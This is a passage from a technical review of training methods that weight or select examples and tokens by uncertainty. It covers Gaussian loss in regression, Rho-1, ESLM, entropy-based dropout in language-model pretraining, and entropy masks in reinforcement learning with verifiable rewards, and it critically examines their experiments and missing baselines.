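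Jordahn and colleagues question how common the slow-learning problem is in practice. They compared several losses on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, and stopped each run when the mean was most accurate on held-out data. Models trained with the Gaussian loss then predicted the mean about as well as those trained with squared error. For example, their average absolute error was about 4% higher for the internal energy of molecules, but about 5% lower for the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found poor mean predictions because they stopped training when the validation *likelihood* was best. This could explain some of the results of Seitzer and colleagues, who selected models by likelihood on the tabular and object-movement tasks. It cannot explain the poor result on the sine wave, where the fit was still poor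 after 10 million updates.

The predicted variances shrank almost to zero in these experiments, as expected from the theory, and needed rescaling on held-out data. Jordahn and colleagues propose training the mean with squared error, freezing the network, and then fitting the variance on held-out examples, so that the variance cannot affect the mean. On most tasks, the resulting likelihoods were at least as good as those from joint training, and in one test 200 held-out examples were enough to beat the jointly trained networks.

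### Which points deserve the discount

Discounting uncertain points makes sense when the uncertainty is irreducible and the network has estimated it correctly, but not when the variance comes from something the network has yet to learn. Zhou and colleagues give the example of guessing a person's age from a photograph. A clear picture of a 35-year-old might have a predicted standard deviation of 2 years, a blurry one 5 years, and a clear picture of an 80-year-old 10 years, because the training set has few people of that age. The Gaussian loss divides their errors by 4, 25 and 100. The discount makes sense for the blurry picture, but the 80-year-old gets the smallest weight of the three even though more training on older faces would help.

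Forecasting electricity prices may be a case where the discount suits the data. Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, added a second output for the spread of the forecast to three existing networks and tested them on five markets. The point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%. For one network, Cataldo also kept the settings its designers had tuned for the original loss, and the average gain was about the same. Two of the versions used β-NLL with β = 0.5 and the third used a Laplace distribution, so in all three the gradient on the forecast is inversely proportional to the spread, rather than to its square as under the full discount. Cataldo notes that earlier work on other kinds of data found that predicting the variance made the mean worse, and leaves open when it helps.

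Zhou and colleagues give uncertain points more weight when some target values are rare. Their method, DUO, multiplies the squared error by 1 + w·σ, where w is larger for rarer target values and training treats σ as a constant. A separate loss trains the variance, and another term organises the network's internal features. On AgeDB, a collection of face photographs, the average error for rare ages fell from 13.4 years with squared error to 9.9 with DUO, while the error for common ages rose from 6.7 to 7.0.

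Only part of that gain comes from the uncertainty. Without the extra term for internal features, the error for rare ages was 10.8 years, compared with 11.5 for an existing method that weights examples only by the rarity of their age. On IMDB-WIKI, another set of faces, the rarity weights did slightly better than the full method, with an error of 22.8 years against 22.9. DUO also has the opposite weakness to the Gaussian loss, because it gives a blurry photograph of an 80-year-old even more weight than a clear one if the blurry one has a higher predicted variance.

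## Choosing tokens during pretraining

A regression network cannot easily distinguish a blurry photograph from a face of a rare age, and a language model has the same problem at every token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, nobody labels which uncertain tokens the model could still learn. Methods that choose tokens to train on therefore need some other signal.

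### How the loss on each token changes

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, looked for that signal in how losses change during training. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens, then fitted a line to each token's losses. They classed a token's loss as falling or rising if its line fell or rose by more than 0.2 nats. They split the remaining tokens by whether their final loss was above or below the average.

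| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Falling | 26% |
| Rising | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

The loss clearly fell on only about a quarter of the tokens. Tokens whose loss stayed high probably had high irreducible uncertainty, and many of those whose loss fluctuated came from messy text such as timetables, bibliographies and strings of symbols. Another 51% were classed as having a low loss, but "low" only meant below average, so the model may still have had something to learn from some of them.

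### Excess loss against a reference model

Rho-1 uses a second model to find the tokens worth training on:

1. Train a reference model with ordinary cross-entropy on a small, carefully chosen dataset.
2. Compute the reference model's loss on every token of the large corpus.
3. During training, subtract this from the current model's loss on the same token. The difference is the excess loss.
4. In each batch, average the cross-entropy over the k% of tokens with the highest excess loss and ignore the loss on the rest.

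Tokens left out of the loss still serve as context. Lin, Gou and colleagues kept 60% of tokens in the loss for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B. They divided the summed loss by the number of kept tokens, so at 60% each kept token counted 1.67 times as much as in ordinary training.

Rho-1 uses the same formula as RHO-LOSS but trains the second model on different data. In RHO-LOSS, the second model trains on a random held-out part of the same data, so the score estimates how much of the loss training could remove. In Rho-1, it trains on the kind of text the current model should become good at, so the score also reflects how closely a token resembles that text. Suppose the current model gives a step in a worked solution a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.6. The excess loss is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. A garbled string that both models give a probability of 0.001 scores zero,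 and so does a forum member's signature that both give 0.05, although the current model could learn the signature.

This makes Rho-1 similar to distillation, which trains one model to match another's output distribution. If the next token were sampled from the reference model, the average excess loss would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ and the usual objective in distillation. Rho-1 uses tokens from real text instead, and selects those with a high excess loss, which pull the model towards the reference.

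*ssToken* (2025), a later fine-tuning method that needs no reference model, credits Rho-1 as the first to explore token-level data selection for large language models. Before Rho-1, *Error Norm Truncation* dropped suspect tokens without using a reference model.

### How much the reference data contributes

Lin, Gou and colleagues compared Rho-1 with ordinary continued pretraining on the same corpus. The table gives average accuracy on nine mathematics tests, except in the last two rows, which give the average on seven tests after they fine-tuned both models on the same 69,000 example solutions.

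| Model | Ordinary training | Rho-1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 21.6 | 38.1 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8 | 66.2 | 10.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, fine-tuned | 50.7 | 56.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 75.3 | 2.7 |

These gains are very large for a method that changes which tokens count toward the loss, but they are uneven. TinyLlama's score rose from 6.4 to 29.8 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only from 23.0 to 24.7 on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU. In a separate run on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, Rho-1 gained 6.8 points on average over 15 benchmarks, and more than 10 on code and mathematics.

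The reference model for mathematics was trained on half a billion tokens of GPT-generated problems and hand-curated data, which ordinary training did not use. The results include no baseline trained on those tokens and no score for the reference model, so the first comparison cannot separate the effect of token selection from that of better data. The gain shrank after fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the advantage came from information that a few good examples could supply.

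A second experiment comes closer to separating them. Lin, Gou and colleagues trained the reference model on OpenWebMath alone and used it to filter the same corpus, keeping the tokens on which the reference had a low loss, a low entropy, or both. On six of the mathematics tests, ordinary training scored 21.5, filtering by entropy 23.0, filtering by loss 23.9, and keeping only tokens that passed both filters 24.8. With the reference model trained on curated data, TinyLlama scored 44.1 on the same tests, a gain of 22.6 points. The best gain without curated data was 3.3 points, about a seventh of that. The scoring rule also differed between the two experiments, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

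The smaller gain does look real. Lin, Gou and colleagues tried 21 combinations of filter and strictness, and 19 beat ordinary training. The two that failed were the ones that kept only half of the tokens, selected by a single score. The best combination's gain of 3.3 points probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked that combination using results from the same tests.

The entropy filter drops the most uncertain tokens, the reverse of MiLe loss, yet both have reported gains. This may be because they measure entropy at different times. MiLe uses the current model, which has high entropy on many tokens it will soon learn to predict. The filter uses a model that has already trained on the corpus, so more of the remaining entropy is irreducible. High entropy can therefore be a reason to train on a token early on but to skip it later.

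When Rho-1 trained on mathematics, its loss rose significantly on the tokens it did not select. Lin, Gou and colleagues observed no harm from this, but suggest that adding a general pretraining loss might prevent overfitting. They did not test models above 7 billion parameters or training runs above 100 billion tokens, and think very large models might learn to favour the useful data without token selection.

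### Selecting without a reference model

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, avoid the reference model by scoring text with the model they are training. Each step has two rounds of selection:

1. Run a batch of sequences through only the first layer or first few layers of the model and make predictions from there.
2. Average the loss or the entropy over each sequence, and drop the sequences with the lowest scores.
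3. Run the full model on the remaining sequences, and drop the tokens with the lowest loss or entropy.
4. Update the model on the average loss of the tokens that are left.

Bal and colleagues drop 5% to 20% of the tokens in each round. Dropping 10% per round keeps about 81% of the tokens, a far larger share than the one in ten that RHO-LOSS kept in its main experiments.

On the same passages, selecting tokens by entropy more often kept punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" where several grammatical continuations were possible, while selecting by loss favoured technical terms such as "alkanes". The loss version minimises the average loss over the hardest part of each batch, which resembles optimising for the worst plausible mix of data. Bal and colleagues offer this resemblance only as an interpretation and do not prove that the method makes the model robust.

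They pretrained models with the GPT-2 architecture on a corpus of 6 billion tokens from seven kinds of source. The table shows how much compute a 124-million-parameter model needed to reach a validation loss of 2.60, relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Compute |
|---|---|
| Random token selection | +298% |
| Rho-1 | +12% |
| Dropping the bottom 10% of tokens by a fixed score | −2% |
| ESLM, token selection only | −2% |
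| ESLM, sequence selection only | −15% |
| ESLM, both | −16% |

Nearly all of the saving comes from dropping whole sequences. Token selection alone saves 2%, and adds one percentage point to the saving from sequence selection. That makes sense because dropping a sequence avoids its backward pass, whereas the loss on any later token still sends a gradient through most of the network.

The result for random selection is hard to accept at face value, though Bal and colleagues take it as proof that the choice of tokens matters. Dropping a random tenth of the tokens leaves the average gradient unchanged and should raise the gradient's variance by only about 11% if the tokens are independent. That cannot plausibly quadruple the compute. The comparison leaves out how many tokens the random run kept, so it may have discarded far more than ESLM did. A random run that also kept 81% of the tokens would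 have been a better control.

For the comparison in the Rho-1 row, the reference model was an ordinary model trained on the same corpus, so it had no better data, and the total includes the compute it used to score tokens. Rho-1's average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 38.5, the same as for ordinary training. This is further evidence that most of Rho-1's gain comes from the curated data.

ESLM's effect on accuracy is small. Across six combinations of model size and data mix, its average score ranged from 0.4 points below that of ordinary training to 0.8 points above, based on each model's best score at any point during training. Some of the individual tests have standard errors of almost five points. ESLM used less compute than ordinary training but took longer. Its 124-million-parameter models reached the target loss in 9.9 to 11.7 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training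 and 17.9 for Rho-1. Bal and colleagues attribute the slowdown to hardware built for dense computation, which handles irregular gaps in the gradient poorly.

ESLM also needed less compute than ordinary training when 5% or 10% of the target tokens were replaced with random ones, saving 5.4% and 5.8% respectively. Those savings are about a third of the 16% on clean text, so noise seems to remove much of the benefit. Noise did not make ESLM worse than ordinary training, as it did the strict high-loss rule that collapsed on mislabelled images. This may be because dropping only a few easy tokens does little to concentrate the errors. If 10% of the targets are wrong and the method drops only the easiest tenth of the tokens, wrong targets make up at most about 11% of what remains.

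### Repeating a small dataset

The main Rho-1 runs went through their corpus about once. Specialised text is scarcer, so developers often train on it many times. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* tested how many passes help, using 100 million tokens of mathematics. With training fixed at 5 billion tokens and general text making up the remainder, 30 passes over the mathematics gave much better accuracy than one. With longer training, accuracy peaked at around 50 passes and then fell sharply. By then the held-out loss had started to rise, almost entirely on high-entropy tokens.

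The paper's explanation is that predictable tokens dominate training. This is doubtful, because a token whose loss is near zero contributes almost no gradient. Memorisation of the uncertain tokens is a simpler explanation. Suppose again that five sports are equally likely to follow "I like playing". A model that gives each sport a probability of 0.2 has an expected loss of log 5, or 1.61, on new text. Now suppose it trains fifty times on one document where the next word is "golf", until it gives golf a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01. Its training loss at that position falls to 0.04, but its expected loss on new text, where golf follows only one time in five, rises to 3.7. Predictable tokens do not carry this risk, because the same token almost always follows in both the training text and new text.

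The method itself, EntroDrop, leaves the uncertain tokens alone and disturbs the predictable ones:

1. Compute the entropy at each position once, with the base model, and mark the half of the tokens with the lowest entropy.
2. At each training step, draw a dropout rate at random between zero and a maximum.
3. Replace each marked token, with that probability, by the average of all the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model.
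4. Raise the maximum along an S-shaped curve, from near zero early on to 0.1 around the point where ordinary training would start to overfit.

The paper describes this as reducing redundant supervision, but its formulas change the model's input and keep the loss on every token. EntroDrop is thus closer to adding noise to the data than to selecting tokens. It also adds little noise, since at the final setting it replaces an average of 5% of half the tokens, or about one in forty, and only in the scarce text.

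In the main experiments, the scarce text was only 20 million tokens. The smallest model trained on it for about 90 passes and the other two for about 30. The control masks tokens at random. Scores are average accuracy.

| Model and tests | No masking | Random masking | EntroDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 44.5 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 54.1 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
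| Qwen3-0.6B, code | 29.0 | 32.9 | 33.0 |

EntroDrop beat random masking by 0.6 to 1.0 points on mathematics and by almost nothing on code. In a separate comparison on the smallest model, masking the high-entropy half of tokens scored 44.8, the same as random masking, while masking the low-entropy half scored 45.3. The table reports each method's checkpoint with the best test average, which inflates all the scores. Choosing tokens by entropy may therefore help, but random masking accounts for nearly all the gain on code.

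Masking predictable tokens probably helps with the uncertain ones indirectly. A model recalls a memorised continuation from its exact context, and replacing a few words of that context makes each pass over the document slightly different. Heavier masking continued to delay overfitting. With a maximum rate of 0.4, the lowest held-out loss fell from 0.704 to 0.670, and the model reached it after more than 125 passes instead of 25. However, mathematics accuracy dropped from 44.3 to 42.7, so a lower held-out loss does not guarantee better answers.

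### Stopping at each token's estimated entropy

Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, try to prevent memorisation directly. They estimate how low the loss on each token ought to go, and train the model towards that value instead of towards zero:

ℓ = Σ |ℓₜ − eₜ|

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary cross-entropy on token t and eₜ is the estimate. The gradient is the usual cross-entropy gradient while the loss is above the estimate, but it changes sign below the estimate and pushes the loss back up. In the "I like playing" example, an estimate of 1.61 would hold the probability of "golf" at 0.2, its true rate, however often the document was repeated in training. None of the positive weights discussed so far could do this.

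A separate model produces the estimates, using an encoder that reads the whole passage and a decoder that predicts one token at a time. The estimate for the last token is the difference between the model's total loss with and without it. Badger and Neligeorge call this the token's entropy, but it depends on which token came next, so it is closer to a second model's loss than to predictive entropy. Their objective is therefore roughly the absolute value of Rho-1's excess loss.

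To provoke overfitting, they trained a model with about 75 million parameters on only 50 million tokens of educational web text, for many passes. The lowest loss on held-out text was:

| Training | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.515 |
| Ordinary, with dropout | 3.440 |
| Entropy estimates | 3.364 |
| Entropy estimates, with dropout | 3.280 |

The estimates helped about twice as much as dropout, and the two gains were additive. The held-out loss stayed stable with the estimates, whereas it kept rising during training without them.

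However, the question about Rho-1's reference data applies here too. Badger and Neligeorge generally trained their estimation models on 13 billion tokens or more, over 250 times the text in this experiment. If the estimates came from one of those models, they contained much outside information about which words are predictable. A control with the same constant for every token, or with estimates from a model trained only on the experiment's 50 million tokens, would show how much that information matters.

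The paper also claims to prove that training below the entropy of the data must harm generalisation. It argues that no model can have an average loss below this entropy, so if that holds for the training and test sets together, a training loss below the entropy forces the test loss above it. But the test loss is normally above the entropy already. Suppose the two sets are the same size, the entropy is 2.5, the training loss falls from 2.6 to 2.0, and the test loss starts at 3.5. The inequality only requires the test loss to stay above 3.0, so it could fall to 3.2. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

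### Training only on the hardest quarter

Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) studied token selection after pretraining, when a model learns to follow instructions, in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for one pass over sets of example answers, computing the loss on only a quarter of the tokens. They picked that quarter by loss, by entropy, by RHO-LOSS score or at random. Only training on the highest-loss tokens consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, where another model judges which of two answers is better.

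To explain why loss did better than entropy, Liu and colleagues estimated reducible and irreducible uncertainty separately. They ran the model many times with different random units switched off. The reducible part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one run gives two options 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 and the individual ones 0.056, so 0.637 is reducible. If both runs give an even split, none of the entropy is reducible. Across the tokens of the instruction data, loss followed the reducible part more closely, while entropy followed the irreducible part. Because this estimate can take hundreds of runs per token, they use the loss as a substitute during training.

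Despite the gain, models trained on only the hardest quarter of the tokens in Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, did worse on tasks outside the training distribution. These included IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys precise formatting instructions. Liu and colleagues fixed this by using self-distillation on the other three-quarters of the tokens, training the model to match the output probabilities of a copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same data. The combined objective did better than ordinary fine-tuning both on AlpacaEval and outside the training distribution. It requires training the model twice, and Liu and colleagues did not tune the 25% threshold.

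### Fresh text and repeated text

Rho-1 and ESLM concentrate training on tokens with a high loss, whereas Badger and Neligeorge restrain training on such tokens. The two approaches are compatible if the right treatment of an uncertain token depends on how often the model has already seen it.

Fresh text contains similar contexts with different continuations, so the gradients cancel once the model has learned the true probabilities. When the same text is repeated, each context always has the same continuation, and the gradient vanishes only when the model is certain of it. The first few passes mostly teach the model something that carries over to new text. After dozens of passes, what remains to be learned at an uncertain position is mostly which word the author happened to choose.

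Whether a selection rule responds automatically when a model starts to memorise a token depends on what the rule compares the loss with. In Rho-1, the token's loss falls below that of the reference model, so its excess loss turns negative and it moves down the ranking. Rho-1 therefore stops training on the token at about the point where Badger and Neligeorge's method starts to raise the loss again. This may be why Rho-1 kept improving when Lin, Gou and colleagues trained TinyLlama on OpenWebMath for several passes, with the nine-test average rising from 38.1 to 40.9. ESLM doesn't compare the loss with a reference model. It drops a token only when the token's score is among the lowest in the batch, so an uncertain token can be well on the way to being memorised before it is dropped.

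The fine-tuning results need a different explanation, since Liu and colleagues trained for only one pass. The damage there seems to come from leaving out the easy tokens. Each contributes little to ordinary fine-tuning, but their combined loss counteracts any update that would disturb what the model already does well. Selection removes this protection. The rising loss on Rho-1's unselected tokens looks like the same effect, and self-distillation amounts to the general training loss that Lin, Gou and colleagues proposed as a safeguard.

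None of these experiments varied both the selection rule and the number of passes over the data. EntroDrop came closest by comparing the masking of high- and low-entropy tokens, but it masked them in the model's input and still computed the loss on every token. A direct test would compute the loss only on the most uncertain tokens, repeat the same text 1, 5 and 50 times, and compare the results with those from a random selection of the same size.

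## Reinforcement learning on the 20% most uncertain tokens

The best-known case for training only on uncertain tokens comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wang, Yu and colleagues discarded the gradient from the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and their models reasoned as well as or better than models trained on all tokens. In RLVR the model trains on text it wrote itself, whereas in pretraining it can memorise which word another author happened to choose.

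### One score for every token

GRPO, the standard algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each question and scores each answer against the others. The score is called the advantage:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score, whether it is part of the deciding step or just a comma.

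Wang, Yu and colleagues built on DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. For each token, DAPO computes the ratio r between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

min(r·A, clip(r)·A)

where clip(r) keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. In a correct answer, training raises a token's probability until it reaches 1.28 times the old value, and then the gradient stops. In a wrong answer, it lowers the probability until it reaches 0.8 times the old value. DAPO also skips questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because they offer no contrast.

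The masked version keeps this term only for the 20% of tokens in the batch with the highest entropy. The other tokens still serve as context.

### Changing the temperature at uncertain positions

The entropy cut-off for the 20% most uncertain tokens is fairly low. On the Qwen3-8B tokens that Wang, Yu and colleagues measured, it was 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

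To test whether the uncertain tokens matter, they varied the sampling temperature while the model answered questions from the AIME competition. The temperature divides the logits, so a high one flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. They set one temperature for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the uncertain tokens than at the confident ones. Raising it moderately at the uncertain tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at the confident ones could produce nonsense.

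Part of this result follows from how temperature works. At a temperature of 2, a 0.99/0.01 choice becomes 0.91/0.09, so the model picks the unlikely token nine times as often. At 0.5 it becomes 0.9999/0.0001, which barely changes what the model writes. Raising the temperature at confident tokens should therefore hurt, and lowering it should have little effect, whatever role those tokens play in the argument. The effect at the uncertain tokens is more informative because it suggests that variety there helps the model find solutions. But a test of sampling cannot show which tokens to train on.

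### Accuracy by model size

Wang, Yu and colleagues trained each of three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with all tokens and once with the mask. They tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question. Length is the average number of tokens per answer.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
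|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | 4,022 | 5,508 |

The gain grows with model size. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity to benefit from extra exploration. But three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and at 32B about three-quarters of the average gain comes from the 60 questions in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Accuracy rose from 55.83% to 63.54% on AIME 2024 and from 45.63% to 56.67% on AIME 2025, while MATH500 and Minerva each improved by about half a point or less.

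At 8B, training on the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens gave similar results. The larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Training on only the least uncertain 80% was much worse than ordinary training, even though it used four times as many tokens as training on the top 20%. This is the firmest result in the paper, but a large drop was likely because the ordinary gradient is already small wherever the model is nearly certain of a token.

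Two further tests extend the claim beyond Qwen on mathematics. In one, the masked 32B model, still trained only on mathematics, beat the ordinary one on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The advantage held whether training used 10% or 20% of tokens, though the accuracy curves were noisy enough that Wang, Yu and colleagues smoothed them over ten points.

The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker. The base model solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so Wang, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B. Training with the mask then beat ordinary training on AIME 2024, but both versions scored so low that the team considers this result less convincing than the Qwen results.

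### Longer answers and missing baselines

Masking lengthened the answers at every model size, by 24% at 32B, 61% at 14B and 37% at 8B. The mask may help by lengthening answers, for example because the model tries more approaches before choosing one. But the masked models also used more computation per question, which the comparison doesn't control for. The 8B model also shows that longer answers aren't always more accurate.

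Wang, Yu and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and kept training the masked 32B model. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.54 to 68.12, the highest in the paper. They did this only for the masked model, so the 4.6-point gain cannot be credited to the mask either.

The denominator is less of a concern here because Wang, Yu and colleagues still divide the loss by the total number of tokens, so the gain cannot come from a higher learning rate on the uncertain ones. It could still come from a smaller update overall, if the updates in the ordinary 32B run were too large. Training on all tokens with a lower learning rate would test that.

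Each AIME score averages 480 answers, so its standard error from sampling is at most 2.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most 3.2. The 32B gains of 7.7 and 11.0 points are well above 3.2, while the 8B gains of 1.3 and 0.8 are well below it. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, because all 16 answers to a question come from the same trained model, and Wang, Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also have no random-selection baseline, which matters more.

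### Repeated runs and a random 20%

Li, Wu and colleagues ran both controls in May 2026 on Qwen3-8B-Base with the same DAPO algorithm. The ± figures show the spread over repeated runs.

| Tokens in the loss | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 ± 0.89 | 34.24 ± 1.07 | 25.69 ± 1.41 | 71.80 ± 1.31 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 ± 0.96 | 32.83 ± 1.33 | 22.94 ± 1.52 | 70.91 ± 1.13 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
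| Top 20% by predictive entropy | 1.84 ± 1.34 | 33.67 ± 0.46 | 27.47 ± 1.52 | 74.41 ± 0.98 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |

On average, training on the most uncertain 20% of tokens scored 0.65 points higher than training on a random 20%, a difference within the spread. So at 8B, most of the surprising results of training on 20% of tokens also hold for a random 20%. Li, Wu and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. If a mask keeps a random share p of the T tokens in a batch, the expected squared distance between its gradient and the full gradient is about (1 − p)/(pT) times the average squared token gradient. For p = 0.2 this factor is 4/T, which is small because T is usually in the tens of thousands or more.

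The average was flat, but the MATH score improved and the AIME score got much worse. Training on a random fifth of the tokens gave the best AIME score of the three. For this model, the method seems to have reduced errors on easier problems and increased them on harder ones.

This contradicts Wang, Yu and colleagues, whose gains were largest on AIME. One possible reason is that these runs limited answers to 8,192 tokens and penalised those that came close to the limit. In the earlier experiments, the masked 8B model's answers on AIME 2024 averaged 9,494 tokens, compared with 6,885 after ordinary training. If the mask lengthened answers here too, many AIME attempts would have reached the limit, while the much shorter MATH answers would still have fit. This explanation is a guess, because the two set-ups also differ in their training problems and denominators, and in whether they rank tokens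 within the batch or within each answer. The controls also provide no direct evidence about the 32B model, where the original gain was largest.

Both groups agree that training on confident tokens alone works poorly. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained on only the 20% of tokens with the lowest predictive entropy, accuracy stayed very low on most benchmarks and answers eventually became extremely short. Training on a random 20% of tokens avoids this because the sample includes about a fifth of the uncertain tokens.

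### Attention entropy is a different quantity

Li, Wu and colleagues' paper is mainly about attention entropy, which is easy to confuse with predictive entropy. When a language model produces a token, each attention layer spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier positions in the text. Attention entropy is the entropy of those weights divided by log N, where N is the number of positions the model can see. The value is 0.20 if a layer attends equally to 4 of 1,000 positions, and 1 if it attends equally to all 1,000.

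Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and predictive entropy was −0.19. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" tended to have high predictive entropy and low attention entropy, while words such as "divide" and "minus" tended to have the reverse.

Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy collapsed in five of eight runs. A method that kept every token worked better. It gave more weight to tokens with low attention entropy early in training and to those with high attention entropy later. This raised the average from 34.39 to between 37.15 and 37.40, depending on which layer supplied the attention weights. That gain is larger than any from predictive entropy in the same set-up, but it is not evidence for training on uncertain predictions.

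### What high entropy picks out

Suppose the model is choosing between two options at some position, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Answers that continue with A turn out correct at a rate a, and those that continue with B at a rate b. Leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that an answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean. If the model picks A, the push on A's logit is that score times (1 − p), and if it picks B, the push is the score times −p. On average, the group's mean cancels and the push is

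p(1 − p)(a − b)

The p(1 − p) part is large when the model is uncertain. The a − b part measures whether the choice affects the result, and entropy carries no information about that. The next table shows four invented positions.

| Choice at the position | p | a | b | Entropy | Average push | Above 0.672? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "thus" | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0 | Yes |
| Two methods of solution | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.050 | Yes |
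| Right formula or wrong one | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.325 | 0.054 | No |
| End of a familiar word | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.056 | 0.004 | No |

The mask keeps the choice between synonyms, where every update is noise. It drops the choice of formula, which has the largest average update of the four, and any position where the model is nearly certain and wrong.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* proves a more general version of this point. The information that the next token carries about the eventual reward cannot exceed the token's entropy. That ceiling is 0.693 nats for the even split and 0.056 nats for the 0.99/0.01 choice. The paper treats entropy as a limit on the credit a token could deserve, not as an estimate of the credit it does deserve.

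Wang, Yu and colleagues found their forking words, such as "however" and "suppose", by ranking words by average entropy, but the mask ranks individual positions, and most of the positions it selects are not forking words. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified tokens that plan the solution. They collected phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions, with phrases such as "let's try a different approach" and "but the problem mentions that". Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others were variations in phrasing or calculation.

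The 10% figure makes entropy look like a worse way to find planning tokens than it is, because planning tokens are rare. If they made up 4% of the text and 60% of them fell in the high-entropy group, they would be only 8% of that group, which is twice their overall share. Planning tokens are also defined by a list of stock phrases, so the definition misses decisions that the model expresses as a number or a formula.

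Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, measured a token's influence more directly. They replaced the token with the model's most likely alternative, let the model finish the answer several times from each version, and compared how often the two versions led to a correct result. Replacing uncertain tokens changed accuracy significantly near the start of an answer but barely affected it near the end. Entropy was high in both places, so an entropy threshold treats the two groups alike.

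Deng and colleagues also tracked which tokens reinforcement learning changes. Once accuracy levelled off, over 99% of token probabilities moved by less than 0.06 after an update, and the large changes fell mainly on high-entropy tokens. Among the tokens that changed most, numerals and mathematical symbols had the highest share (0.039) and logical connectors the lowest (0.031). The gap is small, but it doesn't fit the idea that training mainly adjusts words like "however".

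Earlier in training, by contrast, entropy fell fastest in wrong answers, and many of the tokens with the steepest falls had nothing to do with the problem, such as "flirt" and fragments of foreign script. Some of the uncertainty at that stage is irrelevant to the problem, and training quickly removes it.

Which tokens are uncertain also depends on the model's earlier training. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied tasks that follow a fixed procedure, such as deciding whether two numbers in a financial report refer to the same fact. The uncertain tokens tended to be generic connectors such as "but" and "because" in models trained only with reinforcement learning, and were more relevant to the task in models that had first learned from worked examples.

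These findings help explain why masking changed so little at 8B. Ordinary training already concentrates its changes on uncertain tokens, at much the same positions throughout. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that, in the 14B model, 87% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy before training were still in the top 20% afterwards. It is still unclear why dropping the confident tokens would add four points at 32B, and a random-selection baseline at that size would be the most useful next experiment.

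### Keeping every token

Several later methods keep all the tokens and adjust how training treats them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, object that tokens in a sequence depend on each other, so removing the direct training signal from most of them does harm. They report that masking lowered performance in their own tests. Their method, Archer, changes two limits:

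- It widens the clipping range for uncertain tokens and narrows it for confident ones.
- It weakens the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point, for uncertain tokens and strengthens it for confident ones.

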